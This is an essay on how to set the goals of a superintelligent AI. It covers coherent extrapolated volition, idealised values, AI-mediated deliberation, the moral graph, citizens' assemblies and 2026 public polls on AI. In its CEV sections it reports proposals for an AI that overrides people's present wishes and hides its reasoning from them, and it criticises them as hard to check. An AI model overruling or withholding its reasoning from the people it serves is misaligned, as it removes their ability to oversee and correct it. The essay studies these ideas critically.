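Deferring to an AI about facts is easier to justify than deferring to it about values. CEV has an advantage here because it turns the question of what to value into a prediction about what people would want on reflection. But the AI's greater intelligence helps only with making that prediction, and doesn't ensure that the designers asked it to predict the right thing.

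CEV also gives the programmers no larger share of the outcome than anyone else, and this impartiality could weaken the motive to race. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were highly competent and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. Neither he nor they would take the other's advice about whether to follow their religion. But each side could advise the other to distrust its current opinions and extrapolate everyone's wishes, so he thought he should follow that advice too.

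In Bostrom's version, neither a member of the Taliban nor a Swedish humanist would be happy with a compromise that let girls attend school only up to ninth grade. Both might accept coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because each believes that people would agree with him if they knew more and were less prejudiced.

At least one of them is wrong about that, so their agreement, like the duellists', might last only until the result was known. Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, concedes that agreement is easier while the AI has no answer or keeps its answer secret. CEV could therefore help rivals stop racing to build an AI, but it might only postpone the dispute about what the AI should do.

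### Acting on an unfinished answer

An AI wouldn't have to finish the prediction before doing anything. Bostrom compares it to an agent whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. It can guess what they are, and it has a strong reason to find out. If U stands for a possible goal and w for a way the world might turn out, the agent picks the action with the highest score:

score(action) = Σ over w of P(w | action) × Σ over U of P(U is the right goal | w) × U(w)

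Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that people would, on reflection, want a wilderness turned into cities. Building at once is worth 1 if they would and 0 if they wouldn't, so its expected value is 0.8. Investigating first leads to the right choice but causes some delay, so it is worth 0.9 either way. The AI therefore investigates. If its confidence rose above 90%, it would start building, even if that confidence was mistaken.

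The formula doesn't specify what makes U the right goal, which CEV is meant to do. Bostrom also describes a more exact idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It places a precise mathematical description of one person's brain in a virtual environment with an unlimited computer, and defines the goal as whatever the brain would eventually output. This goal is well defined even though nobody could calculate it, and an AI could estimate it. But someone has to choose the brain and design the environment.

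### Bostrom's alternatives

One alternative is to tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it work out what that means. Haggstrom (2014) discusses this "moral rightness" proposal in a series of posts on Bostrom's book. The proposal would remove the need to decide whose wishes to include or how much agreement is enough, and would protect against humanity's extrapolated wishes being vile. If the AI concluded that there were no moral facts, it could fall back on CEV or shut down.

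Telling an AI to do what is morally right is dangerous because morality might demand too much. If hedonism were true, the right action might be to convert the accessible universe into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. That probably isn't human brains, in which case everyone would die. Bostrom considers a milder instruction, to choose whichever morally permissible action humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would prefer. But if morality permits only the best action, the result is the same. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for people and devote the other hundred billion galaxies to pleasure, so he doesn't want to give morality absolute priority.

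He also considers telling the AI to do whatever people have most reason to ask of it, or simply to be nice. The first might again amount to telling it to do what is morally right, with the same risk. The second works only if the AI interprets "nice" as its designers intended. To explain that meaning, they would probably have to refer to what they would choose if they knew more and had longer to think, which is something like CEV.

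### Where reflection starts and which way it goes

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the theory that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of them would value it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes this kind of theory from CEV, a proposal about what an AI should do. Carlsmith's objections matter for both, because an AI can't predict what an idealised version of a person would want until someone has said what idealising them involves.

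Correcting Fred was easy because he lacked only a fact, and learning it didn't change his clear goal of getting the diamond. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and then check that the instruction hadn't changed. People's values aren't written in one place like this. Reflection has to settle conflicts among their wishes, habits and moral intuitions, so there is no independent record of their values to check the result against.

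Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She considers this brainwashing, but if she read the novel, she would think it had corrected her values. Designers would have to decide whether her idealised self reads it. Even if they include every book and every experience, the order could matter, since someone who reads the novel as a lonely teenager may end up with different values from someone who reads it after raising children.

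Carlsmith considers how to choose the right kind of reflection. Giving everyone full information, whatever each person thinks of the idea, wouldn't settle the choice, because facts alone don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition. With other questions, we can choose a method by checking its answers, as we can check someone's estimates of the time against a clock. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, the outcome of reflection is what makes an answer right, so there is no independent answer to check against.

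Designers could instead use each person's own view of how to reflect. But many people have no settled view, and those who do might be wrong. Some would choose to stop learning early and keep their present beliefs forever. The remaining option is to use the view the person would hold after idealisation. This is circular, and almost any process can produce someone who endorses it, just as a person brainwashed into maximising paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing.

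A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people first make a small improvement they trust, such as removing the threat of extinction, and then choose the next step from that slightly better position. This avoids obvious brainwashing, because the people at the start wouldn't agree to it. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that extrapolation has to start from a person's current self. But the commenter concedes that even early steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, or between groups. A long series of small steps, each acceptable to the people taking it, could still lead to an outcome the original people would have rejected.

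Carlsmith also offers a more tolerant reply, which seems to me the best defence of CEV against this objection because it requires less of the method. A person's possible idealised selves may disagree about much, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. An AI could avoid whatever nearly all of them reject and leave the rest undecided. This would protect people from some disasters, though it wouldn't determine which good future to choose.

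### Whether people would agree

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to reduce disagreement, because many disputes depend on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Some Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, so their wishes conflict, whereas Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's wishes support each other because both men wished everybody well. But hatreds don't always cancel, because two groups that both hate a third can agree to persecute it.

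CEV doesn't require agreement about everything. Bostrom compares this to food. Mixing everyone's favourite dishes would make a terrible meal, but people can agree that food shouldn't be poisonous. The AI would prevent poisoning and let people choose their own dinners. This works less well when doing nothing favours one side. If people still disagreed about factory farming after reflection, an AI that stayed out of the dispute would let the farming continue. Bostrom worried that requiring broad agreement could let some people block protection for animals or digital minds.

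The reply on Arbital is that few people would strongly want to keep hurting animals once a superintelligence had made it unnecessary, so a small group that cared strongly about protecting them could prevail. It suggests a kind of parliament in which each person's extrapolated self can use its limited influence on the issues it cares about most.

The rules for bargaining in such a parliament could be disastrous. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in Bostrom's original design, in which one randomly chosen member decides everything if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Count a good future as 1, nothing at all as 0 and hell as −100. Even if everyone in the other 99% would choose a good future for all, the value they can expect if talks fail is

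0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the design. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

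If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, the AI should report failure. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what people want, but each extra attempt lets them choose more of the outcome themselves. Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and even one bit is enough to choose between two completely different worlds.

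### Checking the prediction

Ellis and Huang could test Claude's predictions about lotteries by waiting to see what people chose, but nobody can give eight billion people perfect knowledge and several extra decades of thought and then compare their conclusions with an AI's forecast. Researchers could test short-distance predictions, for instance by forecasting how people will respond to an argument and then letting them hear it. Success would be encouraging, but it would provide little evidence about long-distance predictions, where people couldn't understand the answer.

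Bostrom replies that some judgements about CEV are easy even today, such as that humanity would surely prefer rich and happy lives to sitting on stools in a dark room in pain. But people already agree about that, so no extrapolation is needed. Nobody can check the hard cases, where CEV departs from what people currently think.

More detailed models of people might improve the predictions, but a sufficiently detailed model might itself be a person, whom the AI could harm. Yudkowsky thought that predictions about the whole population might be enough. For example, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would accept some proposition, without knowing what any individual would think. He also worried that avoiding conscious simulations could bias the results, particularly on the question of which simulations are conscious.

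Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might look appalling to the judge. He expected that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have questioned abolition if they had known it would lead there. The judge would therefore have to accept some shocking outcomes, to allow the moral growth that CEV is supposed to allow, and reject others, to be useful as a safeguard.

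Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and then separately extrapolates those of the project's contributors. The contributors' extrapolated selves can only approve or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. This check could catch a case in which most of humanity turned out to be cruel, but it wouldn't reliably catch a flaw in the extrapolation method, because the same flaw would affect the contributors' extrapolated selves.

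For these reasons, the Arbital account rules out CEV as the goal of the first very capable AI. It recommends starting with a system that performs limited tasks, and treating CEV as something rival groups could agree in advance to attempt later.

### Whether anyone has to accept the result

Even a correct prediction might not settle what to do. Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, which would need a galaxy-sized brain. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light in intricate patterns. He can't explain why, except that it is a bit like happiness, and he doesn't think the patterns are conscious. The ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Joe has to decide whether he is hearing from a wiser self or from something that has become completely alien.

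Idealised selves may also be bad judges of ordinary lives. A comment on Arbital discusses the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected self might find its original's life so limited that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the idealised self only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would see the original as misinformed rather than hopeless. This would also rule out galaxy Joe, though designers would have to decide how much time and resources counted as enough.

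Carlsmith concludes that people can use idealised selves as advisers but don't have to obey them. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self and decide to become someone else. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, defends a role for idealisation but argues that both its critics and its defenders have overlooked how much its possible roles differ. For example, correcting Fred's belief about a box is much less intrusive than replacing his character.

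Yudkowsky was closer to Carlsmith than his proposal suggests. He wrote that CEV would have no moral authority, and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He thought that if someone has heard the argument against their choice and still disagrees, other people should let the choice stand, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He wanted different precautions for an AI that could grant any wish. He thought such an AI would be little better than a murderer if it warned someone that their wish was dangerous and then granted it when they insisted.

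So the AI would sometimes overrule people, although Yudkowsky hoped it would limit itself to something like emergency first aid until they were wise enough to vote directly. He also guessed that it shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, in case they began asking it for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Hiding its reasoning would make the AI even harder to check. OpenAI's specification takes nearly the opposite approach, in which the AI tells people what it knows and lets them decide, as the waiter does when he tells Ana about the pork.

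An AI could respect people's authority by acting only on short-distance predictions, and only after explaining them and getting agreement. This would work well enough for Fred's boxes, but it might work much worse for slavery, because many slaveholders in 1800 had heard the argument against it and still disagreed. However, overruling them didn't require predicting what they would want if they were wiser. The people they enslaved already wanted to be free, and the slaveholders had refused to count what those people wanted.

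## Letting people deliberate before their goals are counted

If an AI predicts what people would want after long reflection, they have to take its answer on trust. People could instead do some of the reflecting themselves. If Fred talks to somebody who has seen the diamond, he changes his own mind about the boxes and can explain why, without anyone having to define an idealised Fred.

Public discussion has already helped set the objective of one important algorithm. In the early 2000s, the United States allocated donated kidneys by how long patients had waited and how much longer they could expect to live. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of consultation with the people affected, officials adopted an algorithm that weighs ten variables. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026)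 write that the result was widely praised, but that the process had a serious limitation because it took 20 years.

They relate this to a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. An election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require anyone to think. An online forum lets anyone argue, but organised groups can dominate it. A well-run discussion among a few hundred people is equal and thoughtful, but it leaves out everybody else.

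In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want to use such discussions to guide governments, companies and powerful AI systems. They define the "will of humanity" as every person's final, considered judgement of every possible future. We can picture it as a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible future. Ana's row would record her order only after the waiter had mentioned the pork. They call for measuring this will in a way that everyone would accept as legitimate, which is close to what Tallinn asked for.

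Konya and colleagues take no position on how to turn the table into a single decision, so the problems with voting rules remain. Deliberation can ease those problems by bringing people's rankings closer together or by producing an option that nobody had listed.

### Group statements drafted by AI

A Google DeepMind team tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. It takes a group's written opinions and returns a statement the whole group might endorse. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

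1. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of group statements, for instance 32 of them.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The participants then rank these themselves.
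5. Everyone writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, picks the draft that would beat every other draft by a majority, if there is one. Adding exact copies of a draft doesn't change which view wins, so the mediator avoids one weakness of standard reward models. The mediator still relies on predictions about people, but those people see the result within minutes and can reject it.

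The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators in 56% of cases, a small lead over an even split, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They found the AI's statements clearer. Those statements also presented the majority's position better, but both kinds included the minority's position about equally well. The AI has a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds where a human mediator takes several minutes, and no human could combine a thousand opinions.

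Groups were less divided after using the mediator, while people who only read one another's opinions remained as divided as before. The team found the same pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population. This makes it less likely that the result came from an unusual sample, but the same researchers ran both studies with the same system.

A mediator could also produce agreement by steering people. The team checked whether biased statements pulled participants' opinions toward the bias and found no such relationship. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, though people may not notice when a chatbot persuades them. In a separate trial, an AI assistant suggested how people might phrase their messages in political arguments (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*). The conversations improved,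 and nobody's policy positions changed. But an AI that suggests politer wording has much less influence than one that drafts a group's conclusion.

The mediator's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave the minority extra weight. Some people would welcome this as a protection for minorities, but the extra weight emerged from the system's training, and nobody had openly decided on it.

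Agreement on a statement can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a group endorses the sentence "We should lower the voting age once schools teach politics properly," but one member thinks schools already do and another thinks they never will. A parliament couldn't use the sentence to decide whether 16-year-olds can vote next year, and an AI that adopted it as a goal would have to side with one of the two members.

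Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can include both the group's points of agreement and its remaining disagreements, so that people can vote on or negotiate the disagreements. This would solve the problem if the system reliably produced such statements. But the models learn to write what people will endorse, and people easily endorse vague sentences. The team found the statements informative in small groups, but warns that larger groups might get short, bland ones.

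*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, in which people reason freely with one another. Participants in these experiments never spoke to each other, which spared them social pressure but also gave them little chance to build the trust they might need to carry out an agreement.

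To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten. The mediator would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. However, layers can magnify a minority's power. If six in ten were enough to prevail at each level, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people could determine the result for all 1,000. Searching for common ground should make this less likely than a series of majority votes would, but nobody has shown how much less.

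Some people won't take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They were reacting to a description and hadn't tried a real system. Still, a process for deciding what AI should do would be badly biased if it put off the people who trust AI least.

Others won't have time to deliberate, because even with an AI mediator they have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save effort, but people would again have to trust a prediction of how they would have changed their minds, and avoiding that is the main advantage of deliberation.

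### The moral graph

The moral graph combines people's values without requiring them to agree on a text. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as what people pay attention to when they choose and care about for more than its usefulness. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

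They tested the method on 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation:

1. Each participant picks one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews the participant about what an AI should consider when it replies. If they offer a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", it asks what good thing the rule protects, or about a choice they have made or a person they admire.
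3. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until it seems right.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which somebody moves from one card's value to another's.
5. Participants read three stories each and judge whether the person became wiser.
6. If most of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrow applies only to a particular kind of situation, such as advising someone in distress.

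A new value counts as "wiser" here if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value captures what was important about the old one or balances it against something else. For example, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Each value passes its score along its arrows to the values people consider wiser. With the usual settings, the score of a value v is

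score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(u) / (number of arrows leaving u)

where the sum covers every value u with an arrow pointing to v. Suppose people judge A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A. Then B and C score 0.15 each, A scores 0.405 and D scores about 0.494. A won two comparisons and D only one, but D comes first because it beat A. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everybody for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

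The aim is to give weight to experience without choosing experts beforehand. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people's judgements came in, it rose towards the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value in one scenario.

Participants liked the process. Almost all (97%) arrived at a values card, 89% thought their value's place on the graph was fair, and about 75% gained respect for the other participants. People who began with ideological slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

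The stories are the weakest part, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then said whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing other participants equally convincing stories in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most participants approved of the moves in both directions, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than anyone's values.

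The method also leaves some conflicts out. About 4% of the time, no value could reconcile two others, so the graph makes no recommendation. Klingefjord and colleagues expect struggles over power to show up as cycles of arrows, and would handle these by voting or by giving people separate AI models. Such gaps are tolerable in a chatbot that gives advice, but they are a bigger problem for humanity's long-term goals, since who gets to control the future is one of the main things people would fight over.

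The graph is much easier to check than coherent extrapolated volition, because anyone can trace an arrow back to the people who approved it. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could propose new values and arrows for people to examine. Each step would be small enough for people to judge, though many small steps could still mislead them.

### Citizens' assemblies

Fifteen minutes with a chatbot isn't long enough to learn much about a difficult subject. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't try to inform its participants at all. A citizens' assembly allows much more time. The organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. Members study briefing materials, question experts, talk in small groups and finally vote on recommendations. They are hard to lobby because nobody knows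 beforehand who will be chosen.

A deliberative poll is similar, but it measures each person's opinions before and after the discussion instead of asking for joint recommendations. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes one held in six middle-income countries on drug-resistant infections. Experts reviewed the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then spent about ten hours over two days in video discussions. They met in groups of eight to ten, where an automated moderator managed the speaking queue and prompted people who hadn't spoken. Each group also drafted questions for a panel of experts.

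A control group answered the final survey without deliberating. This matters because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation, such as a story in the news. If support for a proposal rose by ten points among participants and three points in the control group, deliberation would account for about seven of the ten points.

Meta has run similar online discussions about generative AI. Its forums in 2023 and 2024 each drew more than 1,000 people from several countries, according to the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Participants considered questions such as how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

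Deliberation can change people's opinions without improving them, because whoever writes the briefing can influence their conclusions. An assembly asked how to govern superintelligence may never discuss whether anyone should build it. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed ten participation projects funded by OpenAI and found that they shared several assumptions, most of them unspoken. Organisers can reduce the problem by letting opponents vet the briefing and letting members call their own witnesses. Holding several assemblies with different organisers would be a stronger safeguard, because if they all reached the same conclusion, the framing probably didn't cause it.

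Separate assemblies would also help with sample size. In a random group of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 is weak evidence of which side most people would take. A view held by 1% of humanity has a 37% chance of having no supporter in the group. Discussion adds to the uncertainty, because one persuasive member can shift many votes.

These limitations matter less if an assembly has a suitable task. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether institutions acted legitimately. Both tasks depend on ordinary people's sense of what is acceptable and don't require a complete account of what humanity wants.

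### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. The heads of several leading companies had just agreed that development should slow down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the agreement won't end the race, because American companies are competing with one another inside a larger contest between the United States and China. Companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would then win.

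They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only if he expects someone else to leave.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A government that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p expects 4p from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down if p is above 75%. The governments can therefore slow down without a world authority forcing them, if each has good evidence that the other will too.

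Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness that every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help with verification. But evaluators engaged by a company to apply risk thresholds it wrote won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments, so neither the US nor the Chinese government would have to rely on a body the other controlled.

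Independence would help, but governments might still distrust the assembly. Its members couldn't inspect data centres, so the reliability of their assurances would depend on how much access the evaluators had. The choice of members would be contentious too. If 100 seats matched the world's population, about 18 would go to Indians, 17 to Chinese people and 4 to Americans. The United States might refuse to be bound by such a body, but giving Americans extra seats would weaken the assembly's claim to represent humanity. Other countries might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

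The comparison with a stag hunt may also be wrong. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. If a leader thinks racing ahead of a rival who has slowed down is worth 5, he will race even if he is certain the rival will keep its promise, so a trusted witness wouldn't help. The assembly would have to change what leaders want, perhaps by convincing them that the winner would also be in danger or by making the race unpopular with voters.

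In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes relying on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust. Her proposal could be combined with public deliberation, with citizens helping to decide which risks are unacceptable and inspectors checking whether a system poses them.

Landemore has also set out a broader plan for finding out what people want AI to do and what they want it never to do. Chatbots that already reach about a billion people each would consult the public and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could then amend or replace the earlier versions. If powerful AI arrived early, humanity would at least have the first draft. Landemore concedes that this draft would have limited legitimacy and that the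 AI models summarising the answers aren't neutral. She cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison.

The United Nations could host the final assembly. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of AI governance.

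No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades because people can hold governments to it. Influence that takes decades to build may come too late for AI. She also suggests that countries that refuse to take part should lose access to joint safety research and favourable arrangements for buying chips. This could pressure smaller countries, but the United States and China would be much harder to exclude.

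National citizens' assemblies have had the most effect when governments committed to a way of acting on their advice. Ireland held a referendum on abortion after its assembly recommended changing the law, and voters approved the change in 2018. The French government adopted only some of the proposals from its citizens' convention on climate. A global assembly would have no electorate to confirm its recommendations, so it would depend on the governments and companies it was trying to restrain.

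## Asking the public: surveys and company consultations

Pollsters can question thousands of people within days, while a global citizens' assembly would take months to organise and would hear from perhaps a few hundred. But each survey respondent gets only a few minutes to think, so surveys are better at finding out what people think now than what they would conclude after a long discussion. AI companies have also begun to consult the public about how their models should behave, and they can train an AI on the answers.

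### What Americans say about the promised futures

In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research published a survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country's adults. It asked about the futures that AI developers describe as success, in which humanity survives. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the main results.

| Position | Share of respondents |
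|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20% welcomed a world without work, and 15% were unsure. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

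Teslo argues that these people were rejecting AI that had gone right. Much AI safety work aims to avert a catastrophe, but averting one doesn't ensure a good future. If most people also dislike the future without a catastrophe, developers are asking them to risk extinction for something they don't want. Teslo thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage they now have through their labour and place in institutions.

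A defender of the developers could reply that people are judging a world they have never lived in. Most of what they know about life without a job comes from unemployment, which usually means less money and lower status. Some of the 65% might enjoy a life of leisure if they tried it, just as Fred the hunter-gatherer might change his mind after years of education. But the fact that people could change their minds doesn't give anyone permission to build that world before they do.

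The results also suggest that people distinguish between a superintelligence existing and one being in charge. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI but did not say they wanted no such agents to exist. They may want a powerful tool that takes orders, or they may have been unsure.

The wording of a question can matter far more than sampling error. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticizes an earlier Blue Rose survey about AI and the cost of living. One question asked people to choose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Most people chose the workers, but the question left out the possibility that a policy could help both. ITIF also notes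 that the survey's final slide identified which messages about AI increased support for Democrats.

This criticism is a reason to be careful with the November results, though it concerns a different questionnaire. ITIF's other complaint is weaker. In the earlier survey, 44% of people were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic, while 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful. ITIF considers the first result the real state of public opinion and dismisses the second as an answer to a science-fiction hypothetical. But people can like the AI they use and still not want a superintelligence, and anyone choosing a goal for a superintelligence needs to know what people think of that hypothetical.

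The November question about a button shows how much the choice of options could matter. In that question, 58% said they would stop AI from advancing, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. The button gave no option to slow AI down, so some people who would press it may only want slower development. The 58% is good evidence of unease about the current pace but poor evidence that most Americans want a permanent halt.

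Other polls that autumn also found widespread unease. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in another study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Groups that campaign on AI get similar results. Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of the 1,004 likely voters surveyed backed human oversight of AI. The institute had them choose between opposing statements, a format that tends to produce large majorities, but Quinnipiac and CBS News also found widespread unease and have no campaign to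 promote.

It is less clear how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate and a target of the AI industry. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Yet AI came last among the 13 issues the pollsters asked about, so a politician who ignored a two-thirds majority on AI might lose few votes. An AI also can't tell from a percentage whether people have a mild preference or would make large sacrifices to protect something. Comparisons between chatbot answers have the same weakness.

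### Answers from other countries

Americans make up about 4% of humanity, and there is much less evidence about everyone else. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, write that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI exist yet. Gallup is collecting some in more than 140 countries through its 2026 World Poll, in partnership with Microsoft. Awareness of AI varies so much between countries that a question that is easy to understand in one may confuse people in another.

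The polling company Ipsos has asked about AI in 30 countries since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that in many of them, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. This doesn't contradict the American polls, because Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, and someone can like a translation app without wanting AI to run their country.

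The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence AI, has asked about power more directly. It recruits people online for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, according to its *Global Dialogues*. Participants answer set questions, explain their views in their own words and vote on one another's explanations. The first seven rounds included more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

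The ninth round, which the Collective Intelligence Project reported in August 2026, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries to suppose that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans do. Even then, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. This is more informative than asking whether people want humans in charge, because those who said "never" were willing to accept some less accurate decisions so that humans would keep making them. One widely shared reason was that humans have to live with the results and the AI doesn't.

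Few people wanted to hand decisions to an AI or to another person. When the project asked how their communities should make decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, 8.4% wanted a person to, and 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI in public deliberation, but only 9.5% would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place, and only 13.5% would base new rules or policies on common ground that an AI had identified.

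These answers suggest that a project to build an AI that acts on coherent extrapolated volition would begin without public support. They can't refute the proposal itself, because it depends on what people would want on reflection and the survey recorded their present opinions.

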